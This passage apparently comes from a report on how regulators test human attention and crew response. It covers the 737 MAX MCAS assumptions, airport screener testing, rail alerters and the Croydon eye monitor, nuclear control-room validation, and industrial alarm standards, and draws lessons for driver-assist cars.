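Both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The crew that landed took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize the problem and stop MCAS, ThePrint reports. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out what was happening and told that crew what to do, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

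In its first fix, an emergency directive on November 7, 2018, the FAA told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting the power with two switches, and to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. The directive did not change the aircraft's software. The FAA concluded that 99 of 100 crews could comply and react within 10 seconds, according to the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

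The Ethiopian crew partly did what the directive asked. They discussed the switches and turned them off, but by then the stabilizer was holding the nose down. Aviation Week reports that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel hard to turn, and that the crew switched the power back on to bring the nose up. MCAS then activated again. An evaluator who checked only whether pilots remembered the switches would have counted this flight as evidence that the directive worked.

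One crash cannot disprove an estimate that 99 of 100 crews would cope, but the estimate lacked adequate support because nobody had tested a representative group of crews with all the alerts going off.

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary (A-19-10).
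- Other manufacturers should do the same for their airliners, and the FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem (A-19-11 and A-19-12).
- The FAA should develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses, then write them into its rules and guidance (A-19-13 and A-19-14).
- The FAA should set standards for systems that show a crew which failure to deal with first, then require such systems (A-19-15 and A-19-16).

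The third of these is the most relevant to driver attention. In 2002, before MCAS was designed, a joint study by the FAA and industry found existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

### Testing the revised software with airline crews

Boeing's redesign gave pilots less to do. The new software compares readings from both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and it stops moving the stabilizer while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone. FAA (2020) required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

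Boeing's fix largely avoided the question of reaction time. If the aircraft stays controllable while the pilots work out what has failed, it matters much less whether they take 4 seconds or 40. Boeing could take this approach because its own software had created the danger. The maker of a Level 2 car is less able to do the same, since the driver is there to catch hazards the car misses.

The FAA still wanted to see how airline pilots used the new design. Boeing and the FAA tested four crews, three from the United States and one from abroad, in an engineering simulator. Each crew had a captain and a first officer. The pilots had varying levels of experience and came from airlines that operated the 737 MAX. FAA test pilots and human-factors specialists helped plan and run the sessions, and European and Canadian officials observed.

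Boeing chose seven scenarios based on how hard the failures were to detect and manage, and the FAA accepted them. In one, an angle-of-attack sensor broke off as the aircraft took off. In another, the flight computer issued a false trim command while the autopilot was on. Each crew flew at least four scenarios. The number was limited because of session length and because crews who kept meeting similar failures would have learned what to expect.

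The specialists assessed whether pilots acted as Boeing had assumed, whether crews made errors that Boeing's analysis had missed, whether the design tolerated errors, and whether the workload was acceptable. The FAA concluded that a properly trained crew could manage the original sensor failure without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The FAA's account of the crew tests includes no reaction times or error counts, so outsiders cannot judge how comfortably the crews coped.

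The test also used only four crews, who flew at least 16 runs at four scenarios each. Even if every run had gone perfectly and the runs were independent, the true failure rate could have been as high as 17% (1 − 0.05^(1/16)), at 95% confidence. To show that 99 of 100 crews would succeed, the FAA would have needed about 300 crews in a row without a failure. A test with four crews can reveal a design that confuses most pilots, but not one that one crew in 50 would fail to handle. This is another reason to prefer a design that doesn't depend on a fast response.

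The FAA also tested a change to the crew's procedures and rejected it. Some foreign authorities had suggested letting pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, because the noise and vibration are distracting. Six FAA pilots, from 5 feet 6 inches to 6 feet 6 inches tall, and their colleagues ran 42 test cases over 15.5 hours of simulated flight. The crews eventually managed to pull the breaker, but they could not keep their belts and harnesses properly fastened while doing so, and they had to neglect their main duties. One pilot had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker stopped the shaking but created new hazards that were hard to notice.

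The FAA decided that the procedure was riskier than the noise of a continuing false alarm, but the European and Canadian authorities later allowed it. Both positions are defensible because the test measured how hard the breaker was to reach but not how much the alarm harms a crew's performance.

Regulators evaluated the training separately. In September 2020, a joint board of American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities ran sessions in London with pilots from several countries. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the pilots had varied experience with the 737 MAX. An FAA board had concluded from an earlier version of the software that pilots needed only ground training. The joint board concluded that they also needed simulator training, including practice with a runaway stabilizer and with a false sensor reading on takeoff. The FAA lifted its grounding order that November.

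### Response-time assumptions since 2020

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since September 26, 2024, standardizes how manufacturers assess failures in flight controls, engines and other systems. It is unclear how far the rule changes what manufacturers may assume about pilots.

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, has done some of the more specific work. GAMA (2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the two accidents and treated pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots as separate topics. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a December 2024 guide to predicting crew errors. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), published a year later, explains step by step how to choose pilots for such tests. Manufacturers do not have to follow any of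 these documents.

As of 2026, regulators do not appear to have set a new general figure to replace the old assumption that pilots respond within a few seconds. That may be sensible, since any single number would be wrong for many failures. A pilot who sees one familiar warning in daylight will respond much faster than one who gets five at once just after takeoff. The alternative is to measure how pilots respond to each serious failure with all of its alerts, which is slower and costs more.

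### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Certification tests show how crews handle a failure once it begins, and researchers have studied what pilots do during the long quiet periods beforehand.

In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the gaze of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude far more than the displays that show what the automation is doing. They often failed to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Sometimes they looked at the display but did not understand what the new mode would make the aircraft do. A camera that counted glances would have scored those cases as good monitoring.

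For *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had 18 airline pilots fly a 747-400 simulator with either a lower or higher level of automation. From time to time, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and the pilots assigned the thought to one of three categories.

| Pilots' thoughts | Lower automation | Higher automation |
|---|---|---|
| The task at hand | 50% | 27% |
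| The flight more broadly, such as planning ahead | 29% | 56% |
| Something unrelated (the remainder) | 21% | 17% |

Pilots spent much of the time freed by automation thinking ahead, as designers hope, so more automation did not simply lead to more daydreaming. How well the flight was going made more of a difference. Unrelated thoughts made up 21% of all thoughts when the flight was going to plan and 7% when it wasn't. They peaked at 25% when pilots were not interacting with the automation at all.

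Asking pilots about their thoughts can detect a kind of inattention that tracking their gaze cannot. But pilots may not want to admit to a researcher that they were daydreaming, and each question reminds them to concentrate, so the true share of unrelated thoughts on an ordinary night flight could well be higher than reported.

In a second study, *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), Casner and Schooler observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring. They did not find the steady decline over time that Mackworth had found with his clock. Pilots missed things mostly because another task interrupted them, and when nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered. They tended to save mind-wandering for moments when it would do little harm, but if no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things. A longer test is therefore not automatically better for a regulator, because a two-hour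 simulator session without interruptions could miss the main cause of the errors.

### Observers on ordinary flights

Airlines can check crews with a line operations safety audit, a method road regulators lack. A trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat on scheduled flights and records the conditions the crew faces, such as bad weather or a late runway change, along with the crew's errors and whether anyone caught them. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s.

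The observer can see many of the effects of attention, though not attention itself. A pilot may skip a callout, fail to check a setting the other pilot entered, or let the aircraft pass its assigned altitude. The observer records these errors whether or not a warning sounds, so the measure does not depend on the software under study.

In an audit, unlike the check flights on which a pilot's job may depend, crews can refuse to take part, the records contain no names, and the airline agrees not to use them for discipline. Afterwards, pilots and managers review the data together and remove mistaken entries. These rules exist because pilots who fear punishment will follow procedures strictly on the day they are observed. Even with the rules, a nearby observer probably makes most people more careful, so an audit is likely to undercount errors.

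Airlines can repeat an audit to see whether a fix has changed behavior. Continental Airlines ran one in 1996, trained its pilots in managing errors, and ran another in 2000. In the International Civil Aviation Organization's manual *Line Operations Safety Audit* (2002), a Continental captain reports that 70% fewer approaches failed to meet the airline's criteria for a stable approach and that pilots used checklists better.

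That is more direct evidence than NHTSA has published about the Autopilot remedy, because it describes what operators did on ordinary trips before and after a change. But Continental had no comparison group. Its aircraft, routes and pilots also changed over four years, and the second set of observers knew what the training was supposed to achieve.

### False weapons in real bags

Airport security measures attention more directly. Guns and bombs almost never appear in X-ray images of bags, so a supervisor cannot tell from a month without a discovery whether a screener is careful. Threat image projection therefore inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who flags the bag sees a message that the weapon was artificial, and one who passes it is notified of the miss.

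A screener's hit rate is the share of projected weapons they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary bags they flag. This invented example covers 5,000 bags for each of two screeners.

| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Projected weapons flagged | 85 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Ordinary bags flagged | 245 of 4,900 | 980 of 4,900 |
| Hit rate | 85% | 92% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
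| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.7 | 2.2 |

B has the higher hit rate but also flags four times as many ordinary bags as A, and anyone can raise their hit rate by flagging more of everything. Psychologists therefore measure how well a screener tells weapons from harmless objects with d′, which equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For A, this is 1.04 − (−1.64), or about 2.7. A is better at telling the two apart, while B is more willing to stop a bag. An airport that has the staff for 735 extra searches to catch 7 more weapons might still prefer B.

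The false-alarm rate is less certain than the hit rate because the software has a record only of the weapons it inserted. Some bags without an inserted weapon contain a real pocketknife or a large bottle, and a screener who correctly flags one can be counted as raising a false alarm.

The main advantage of testing screeners with projected weapons is the large number of trials. Detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 80% to 88%, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as in the crash calculations, takes about 325 projected weapons before a change and 325 after it. If one in every 50 bags has a projected weapon, each period requires about 16,000 bags, which a busy airport can X-ray in a day. An evaluator would want more than one day of data to cover more than a handful of screeners, but weeks would be enough, whereas crash data would take years.

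The main objection is that artificial weapons change the behavior they are supposed to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A screener who expects a projected weapon every 50 bags is therefore likely to search more carefully than one who expects none. The messages probably help too, as Mackworth's feedback did.

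Airports want this effect, so it is a drawback only for measurement. As long as the projections keep running, the hit rate measures how screeners perform in their normal work. It would probably overstate how well they would do with the projections switched off, so an airport that used them for only one test week a year would learn little about performance during the rest of the year.

Screeners may also learn to recognize the fakes. An inserted weapon can have unnaturally sharp edges or lie where no real object would fit, and a screener who has worked with the same image library for a year has seen some of its pictures many times. The hit rate then partly measures memory. An airport can check for this by adding new images and comparing the hit rates. If screeners catch 90% of the old images and 70% of equally difficult new ones, 70% is closer to the share of real weapons they would catch.

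Inspectors can also try to carry real or replica weapons through a checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That result is not comparable with a hit rate from projected images, because the testers tried to hide the items, and some items also had to get past body scanners and searches. But projected images test only the person at the X-ray screen, and only with weapons in the image library, while the undercover testers could try other weapons and other ways through the checkpoint.

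## How rail checks driver vigilance devices

Train drivers, like airport screeners, spend much of their time watching for things that seldom happen. Railroads monitor them with cab devices that stop the train if the driver fails to perform a required physical action. The simplest is the dead-man's control, a handle or pedal that the driver must keep pressed. If the driver collapses and releases it, the brakes come on. An alerter requires an action at intervals, so it can also catch a driver who has fallen asleep with a hand still on the controls.

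A dead-man's control cannot detect that a driver has stopped paying attention if the driver keeps holding it. On May 17, 2019, a tram driver in Manchester failed to stop at a platform, then passed a stop signal into the path of another tram, whose driver braked in time. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2020) concluded that the first driver had temporarily lost awareness because of either a medical event or a lapse in focus. The tram's safety device did not detect this loss of awareness.

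### The alerter cycle

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) requires an alerter on the controlling locomotive of American freight trains that run faster than 25 mph. Under section 229.140 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the cycle works like this:

1. A timer starts from zero.
2. The timer restarts whenever the driver presses a reset button or makes certain ordinary control movements. The rule lists six, which involve the throttle, the horn, the bell and three brake controls. At least three of them must work as resets at any time.
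3. If the driver does none of these things, an alarm sounds when the interval ends. On locomotives that entered service after early June 2013, a visual warning must come at least 5 seconds earlier.
4. If the driver still does nothing, the alerter applies the brakes.

The interval in seconds is 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take 10 seconds. At 60 mph that is 40 seconds. The formula gives a distance of two-thirds of a mile (2,400 ÷ 3,600) at any speed, because the interval shortens in proportion as the train goes faster. Below 20 mph the formula no longer applies, and the interval must be between 110 and 130 seconds.

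| Speed | Interval | Permitted range | Distance covered in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | No formula | 110 to 130 s | 0.31 to 0.36 miles |
| 30 mph | 80 s | 70 to 90 s | 0.58 to 0.75 miles |
| 45 mph | 53 s | 43 to 63 s | 0.54 to 0.79 miles |
| 60 mph | 40 s | 30 to 50 s | 0.50 to 0.83 miles |

The train travels farther than this before it starts to slow, because the driver gets time to respond to the alarm. On one older alerter, a light began to flash at the end of the interval, a whistle followed 10 seconds later, and the brakes came on 17 to 20 seconds after that. At 60 mph, a train with that alerter would cover about 1.1 miles between the driver's last action and the start of braking.

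Before a train leaves its initial terminal, someone must let the timer run out and confirm that the brakes apply. This is a good test of the timer and the brakes, but it doesn't assess the driver, who does nothing during it.

### Drivers who kept the alarm silent

Before dawn on June 28, 2004, a Union Pacific freight train hit another train that was pulling into a siding at Macdona, Texas. The collision punctured a tank car and caused a fatal release of chlorine. In the previous 31 hours, the Union Pacific driver had spent about an hour and a half in bed and had taken naps on a sofa.

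The engineer was traveling at 46 mph when he passed a signal that required him to prepare to stop. He then gave three short blasts of the horn and moved the throttle down one notch. But he did not dim his headlight when he met the other train about 30 seconds before the collision, as he should have, and he did not brake when the stop signal came into view. The alerter's interval at that speed was about 53 seconds, and his use of the horn and throttle kept the alerter from sounding.

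The NTSB concluded that he was falling asleep and that these movements were "nearly reflexive". The cab had no camera, so investigators had to infer sleep from his work schedule and the record of how he used the controls. The case against the alerter holds whether or not he was asleep, because it worked as designed and still stayed silent while he ignored the signals.

This concern often starts from an earlier accident that provides weaker evidence. On August 9, 1990, a Norfolk Southern train ran past a stop signal near Sugar Valley, Georgia, at 3:13 a.m. and hit another train, killing three people. The driver had been awake for more than 17 hours. The NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991) found that he could have reset the alerter by reflex while asleep. A sleeper can perceive a bright flashing light through closed eyelids, and a familiar signal can trigger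 a practiced response without fully waking the person.

The NTSB reasoned that he must have responded to the alerter near the end, because he last moved the throttle more than 60 seconds before the collision and the light should have started flashing after 60. But by the NTSB's figures, he last moved the throttle about 2,500 feet from the point of impact and applied the emergency brakes 361 feet from it. At 27 mph, the train would have covered the distance between those points in about 54 seconds, so the light may never have started flashing before he braked. Resetting an alerter while asleep is plausible, but this accident doesn't show that it happened.

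An automatic system can also reset the alerter. Two Union Pacific trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas, at 2:28 a.m. on August 17, 2014, killing two crew members. Nearly five minutes before the collision, the driver of the southbound train had started an automatic horn sequence meant for road crossings, which repeated for about four minutes. Tests on a similar locomotive showed that every automatic blast restarted the alerter, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015).

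The NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* concluded that both members of the southbound crew had fallen asleep and that the horn sequencer was a contributing cause. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended* (2015) reported that Christopher Hart, then the board's acting chairman, said the alerters had treated automated events as human inputs. Union Pacific modified the 40 locomotives in that series. A departure test like the one now required would probably have missed the fault, because the alerter would have passed as long as nobody sounded the horn during the test.

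The FRA could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the crash. The alerter could have sounded twice while the horn was repeating. But the train hit the other one within 44 seconds of the horn stopping, before a 53-second timer could run out. At 45 mph, a train covers more than half a mile in 44 seconds.

Alerters may still be useful. After two trains collided at Anding, Mississippi, on July 10, 2005, the NTSB (2007) listed the lack of an alerter on the lead locomotive as a contributing cause, because one might have prompted the crew to pay more attention. Accident reports also leave out any cases where an alerter woke a driver in time.

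### Asking more of the driver

The obvious improvement is an alerter that a sleepy driver cannot reset by reflex. After the Sugar Valley accident, the NTSB asked for research into one that would require a cognitive response. For example, the driver might have to enter the meaning of the last signal instead of touching a switch.

A demanding task takes attention away from the track. The NTSB noted that older alerters had interfered with drivers' work, and that drivers often tampered with them as a result. A harder task could also become routine with practice, just as some car drivers learn the timing of their warnings. Under the current American rule, drivers can still respond to an alerter just by moving the horn control.

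Railroads can also check drivers' behavior with recorder data from ordinary trips. After Sugar Valley, Norfolk Southern wanted to know how drivers normally braked for that siding, so it took the recorder tape from a similar train whose crew did not know anyone was studying them. That train had stopped about 300 feet short of the signal. A railroad could check the recordings from hundreds of trains for late braking or missed horn signals before an accident. Those measures are more useful than a count of alerter resets because they depend on whether the driver understood the signals.

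Supervisors also test whether crews follow operating rules, but the quality of these tests varies. In a review that began after Macdona, the FRA found that Union Pacific's program did not give a realistic picture of how well its employees followed the rules. In November 2004, the agency used its enforcement powers to put the railroad under a compliance agreement.

### Sandilands and the eye monitor

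On November 9, 2016, a tram near Croydon, in south London, reached a curve with a 20 km/h limit at 73 km/h and overturned. Seven of its 69 passengers died and 61 were injured. According to RAIB's *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), the driver had probably lost awareness, possibly because of a microsleep, on a stretch where he had little to do. The tram had no device to monitor his alertness or brake automatically if it went too fast.

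RAIB recommended that British tramways look for systems that could reliably detect how attentive a driver is and respond automatically with an alarm, the brakes or both. It noted that devices that rely on force applied to the controls do not necessarily detect an inattentive driver.

London Trams and its operator, Tram Operations Ltd, had already installed such a system, called Guardian, in October 2017. It uses infrared sensors and a camera to track the driver's eyes, face and head. If it detects fatigue or distraction, it sounds an alarm and vibrates the seat.

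Guardian cannot stop the tram. Stewart (2020), writing for Britain's rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), gives two main reasons. Guardian had no rating for use in a safety-critical system, so the companies believed they could not get approval to connect it to the brakes. It also could not distinguish an inattentive driver from one watching something to the side, such as a pedestrian about to cross. If Guardian controlled the brakes, that mistake could cause needless braking in a city street and injure passengers, rather than just annoy the driver with a vibration.

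The operator reported large improvements:

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue events recorded by Guardian | 382 in 11 months (April 2018 to February 2019) | 167 in 10 months (April 2019 to January 2020) |
| Drivers with repeat events in a shift | 13 | 6 |
| Drivers with a single event | 130 | 76 |

Fatigue events fell from about 35 a month to 17. The operator separately reported a 44% drop in microsleeps and drowsiness between April 2018 and January 2020, and Stewart doesn't explain why the two figures differ.

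Guardian was already in the trams during both periods, so the comparison cannot show what happened when drivers first got the alarm. The operator had also used the data to redesign work schedules between the two periods. Better schedules may well have reduced fatigue more than the alarms did, in which case Guardian helped mainly because managers could use its data to find the problem. The totals also came from Guardian itself, so a change in its sensitivity could have changed them, as with warnings in cars.

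The operator's best evidence is that hazard braking caused by driver error, which Guardian does not measure or enforce, fell by 52%. The operator called this braking the greatest source of harm to passengers on its network. But there was no comparison with another tramway, and Croydon's drivers had also gained new signs and a separate system that warned them when they were speeding.

The operator also reported no safety incidents after a Guardian alert. This is reassuring about the lapses Guardian caught, but it doesn't cover any it missed. Serious accidents are also too rare to be a useful measure, since the operator estimates that a tram overturns about once in 125 years.

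Many drivers opposed the device. The union Aslef said nobody had consulted its members about a camera pointed at their faces, according to the BBC's *Croydon crash*. The trade publication SHP wrote that about 20 members had reported problems, including blurred vision, headaches and dry eyes, and that Transport for London replied that an independent body had tested and certified the device. Aslef's tram drivers voted 96% in favor of industrial action, according to *Eyes right! Tory ranter Philp volunteers as human guinea pig* (2017) in Inside Croydon, a local news site that sided with the union.

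LBC's *Train Safety Bosses Want To Put Spy Devices In Drivers' Cabs* (2018) reported that the drivers eventually called off the strike and that by late 2018 the ORR was interested in using the device on trains. Twenty complaints do not establish that the infrared light caused the symptoms. But the dispute matters for evaluation as well as labor relations, because a railroad needs its drivers' cooperation to learn whether an alert was justified.

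In August 2020, the ORR accepted that Croydon had implemented the recommendation. Stewart noted that no law had ever required a tram to stop whenever its driver became inattentive.

### Cameras that only record

Section 229.136 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which the FRA adopted in 2023, covers image and audio recorders in locomotives. It requires inward-facing cameras on the leading locomotives of intercity and commuter passenger trains, but not on freight trains. The cameras must record the crew, but the rule does not require software that judges attention or sounds an alarm.

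Investigators could still use recordings to answer questions they have had to leave open. At Macdona, video might have shown whether the driver's eyes were closed when he sounded the horn. A railroad could also compare a sample of ordinary recordings with the alerter's log to see how often drivers reset the alerter without looking up. Both uses depend on working cameras, and Inside Croydon reports that the cab cameras showing the driver in Croydon's trams were not functioning at the time of the Sandilands crash.

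### Brakes that do not depend on the driver

Rail also relies on automatic train protection, which stops a train whether or not the driver is paying attention. The NTSB described a planned version in its Sugar Valley report. Equipment on the track and in the locomotive would send the train's position and speed to a computer, which would calculate the stopping distance and trigger the locomotive's brakes if the train was going to pass a stop signal.

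In 1987, the NTSB had asked the FRA to require such a system. Congress later made railroads install one, called positive train control, on many main lines. The NTSB concluded that it would have prevented the Hoxie collision, even with both crew members asleep. Hart said that operators "can make errors even on their best days", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Rules Crew Was Likely Asleep During Fatal Arkansas Freight Train Crash*.

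Automatic protection makes the regulator's job much easier. Engineers can run a train toward a stop signal without braking, measure where it stops, and repeat the test at different speeds and weights. Like the tests of Tesla's steering circuit, these tests check a machine, so they don't require tired drivers. Where the machine protects against a danger, the regulator needs to prove less about attention.

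In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automated monitoring* generally requires a passenger train to have an alerter or a dead-man's control when it runs on lines without cab signals, automatic train control or automatic train stop. The railroad sets the timing, taking into account the train's maximum speed and the signal system's capabilities.

Automatic stops can create new dangers, so they also need testing in the surroundings where trains run. In January 2018, a vigilance device stopped a freight train at a level crossing near Doncaster, England. The crossing's barriers were up and its warning equipment was off, and a car ran into the last wagon, according to RAIB's *Stainforth Road* (2018). The car's driver had scratches and bruises.

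The larger limitation is that automatic protection works only against dangers the system has information about, such as passing a red signal or exceeding a speed limit. Croydon installed automatic braking at 13 high-risk places. A beacon triggers the brakes if a tram is over the limit by more than 5 km/h or 10%, whichever is greater. Where the limit is 20 km/h, the brakes would come on above 25 km/h, far below the speed of the tram at Sandilands.

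But the operator estimates that overturning accounts for only about 9% of the expected harm from deaths and injuries combined, while collisions with road vehicles and people account for about 84%. Other people's mistakes cause many of those collisions, and an attentive tram driver could not prevent them all. But the beacons do nothing about a pedestrian who steps onto the track, so the operator still has to show that its drivers are watching, as the maker of a Level 2 car must.

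## How industrial control rooms are validated with operators

Nuclear power plants also have automatic protection, which shuts down the reactor when a measurement such as pressure passes a limit. Operators still have to work out what has failed and bring the plant to a stable state. Before a new control room goes into service, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects its designer to show that ordinary crews can do this. The designer runs an integrated system validation, in which real crews operate the complete design in a simulator, and compares the results with criteria set in advance. The NRC reviews the method and the results.

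The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, better known as NUREG-0711, describes what the agency's reviewers look for. The current version dates from 2012. It is guidance rather than law, but it covers test crews in much more detail than the aviation rule on crew error does.

### Crews, scenarios and measures

Test crews should resemble the people who will run the plant, so instructors and engineers cannot stand in for licensed operators. The designer should not use members of its design organization, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews chosen for their skill. The people running the test must never have worked on the design, though they may work for the same company. Crews train in the new control room until their results stop improving, but they don't rehearse the test scenarios.

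The simulator has to match the real control room, including its lighting, its noise and the delay before a reading appears. It also includes displays that operators don't need in any scenario, because they can affect how operators use the ones next to them.

Scenarios should cover normal operation, failed instruments, accidents, and situations likely to cause mistakes, such as a burst of signals after a quiet period. The NRC warns against relying too much on textbook accidents or on scenarios that everyone expects to end well. A harder case is a steam generator leak, in which radioactive water from the reactor escapes into the clean water that makes steam. The main sign is radiation in the clean water. If the radiation monitors have also failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. The procedures may not identify the leak, so the crew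 may have to reason from their knowledge of the plant.

The table shows the main kinds of measure, with an example of each.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Plant performance | Whether the water level stayed within its limits |
| Task performance | How long the crew took to isolate a leak, and any steps they missed or added |
| Situation awareness | Whether the crew's account of the plant matches its actual state |
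| Workload | The crew's ratings of how demanding the scenario was |

Situation awareness is the measure closest to attention. A crew that has misunderstood the plant can still press the right button by habit or luck, but asking them a question such as "which pumps are running?" can reveal the misunderstanding.

The designer must state which measures decide whether the control room passes and which only help to explain the results. The designer must also set and justify a criterion for each measure. If an analysis shows that a crew has 30 minutes to start a backup pump, the designer might require crews to start it within 20. The NRC asks for such a margin because performance varies more in service than in tests. Other criteria come from an existing control room or from expert judgment. Criteria based on judgment are easier to adjust to fit the results, but setting them before the tests limits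 this, as it would in a trial of driver monitoring.

If performance falls short of a criterion, the designer records a "human engineering discrepancy". The designer must resolve any discrepancy involving a pass/fail measure before the NRC accepts the design. It may leave some others unresolved if it can justify doing so, but it must consider whether several small problems add up to a serious one. The designer should normally check a correction with the same method used to find the problem, so if tests with crews revealed the problem, crews generally test the correction too.

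### Twelve reactors in one control room

The American company NuScale designed a plant in which six licensed operators would run 12 small reactors from one room. The NRC had set a maximum of two reactors per control room, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. NuScale therefore had to show that six people could keep track of all 12 reactors.

In August 2016, two crews each completed three scenarios chosen for their high workload and risk, some involving trouble in several reactors at once. NRC staff watched one of the two weeks of testing. When power rose unexpectedly in one reactor, the operators noticed within seconds of the change appearing on their displays, according to *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the NRC's safety evaluation of the design. The agency found the crews' task performance, situation awareness and workload acceptable.

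That makes six runs. Even if all six had been faultless, the failure rate could be as high as 39%, by the calculation used earlier for the 737 MAX crews. The uncertainty is greater than that because runs by the same crew are not fully independent.

The 2016 test concerned staffing. NuScale's integrated system validation followed in 2018 and was about four times larger, with 22 operators. They included recent graduates, former Navy operators and people from commercial plants, and they trained for five and a half months beforehand. No NuScale plant existed, so the company could not recruit people who had operated one. The graduates' inexperience may have made the test harder, or it may have made it easier because they had no habits from older control rooms to unlearn.

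NRC staff examined the scenarios and the test plan before the validation began, early enough for NuScale to correct faults in the method. They then watched two of the seven weeks of testing. NuScale recorded discrepancies, but the NRC found that none led operators to make significant errors or had direct safety consequences. In a later audit, the NRC set out to check whether design changes made after the tests had undermined the results.

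These tests are too small to give a reliable error rate, but NuScale's design requires little operator action. Its accident analysis doesn't rely on any, and its wider risk assessment identified only two important actions. The validation indicated that trained operators could complete both within the assumed times, which is a fuller test than Boeing gave its original assumptions about 737 MAX pilots.

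### When a digital change needs a new test

Many older plants are replacing dials and switches with screens. Under NUREG-0711, NRC reviewers expect a validation if a modification may change operators' tasks, make those tasks more demanding, or affect displays and procedures in ways that could worsen performance. A minor change that should have little or no effect on workload or errors may not need one.

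Replacing a gauge with a digital one that shows the same reading in the same place would probably not require a new validation. Moving 40 gauges onto screens that operators have to page through probably would, because finding a reading becomes a separate task. Testers can concentrate on the tasks that changed, but should also check whether habits from the old panel cause mistakes on the new one.

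If a plant makes a large change over several shutdowns, operators may work for a whole refueling cycle in a control room that is partly old and partly new. That temporary arrangement may need its own validation if it affects tasks important to safety.

Small changes are harder to control. The NRC warns that many separate upgrades can leave a control room with inconsistent displays and operators with too little training on each upgrade. It asks plants to keep such upgrades consistent but doesn't say when their combined effect requires a new validation. Each upgrade could seem minor by itself, just as each software release in a series might delay a driver's warning only slightly.

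The NRC expects plants to monitor operators' performance throughout the plant's life, for instance during regular simulator training, and to correct any decline before it compromises safety. Plants don't have to repeat the full validation periodically. Car owners have no equivalent to simulator training in which a regulator could look for a decline.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Refineries and chemical plants generally don't have to validate their control rooms the way nuclear plants do, but their control systems log every alarm, which gives them a continuous record of the demands on their operators. The main guidance on alarms is the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 based on it, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users.

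Under these standards, a signal should be an alarm only if the operator needs to respond to it in time to prevent a consequence. Engineers review each proposed alarm and write down its cause, the right response and the time available. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the signal should not be an alarm. ISA-18.2 suggests these targets for one operator, based on at least 30 days of data:

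| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate | About 1 alarm per 10 minutes, with about 2 the most an operator can manage |
| Busiest 10 minutes | 10 alarms or fewer |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than about 1% |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. By the usual definition, it starts when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes.

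A plant has to check for alarm floods as well as average alarm rates. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so an operator could face more than 10 alarms in 43 of them, or about 7 hours, and the plant would still be within the 1% limit. This is partly why there is a separate target for the busiest 10 minutes.

The standards also require plants to control changes to alarms and to keep measuring performance afterwards. A drop in alarms, like a drop in car warnings, is ambiguous. Engineers may have fixed a faulty sensor that kept triggering false alarms, or they may have widened a limit so that the operator now learns of a problem too late. To find out which, a plant can check how often the process left its safe range and whether operators corrected it in time. The time an operator takes to acknowledge an alarm is a weaker measure, because an operator, like a train driver pressing a reset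 button, may acknowledge it without paying attention to the problem.

### The last 11 minutes at Milford Haven

On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, and operators kept feeding liquid into a vessel that could not drain. About five hours after the trouble began, liquid burst a pipe in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. The escaping hydrocarbons exploded and injured 26 people, none seriously.

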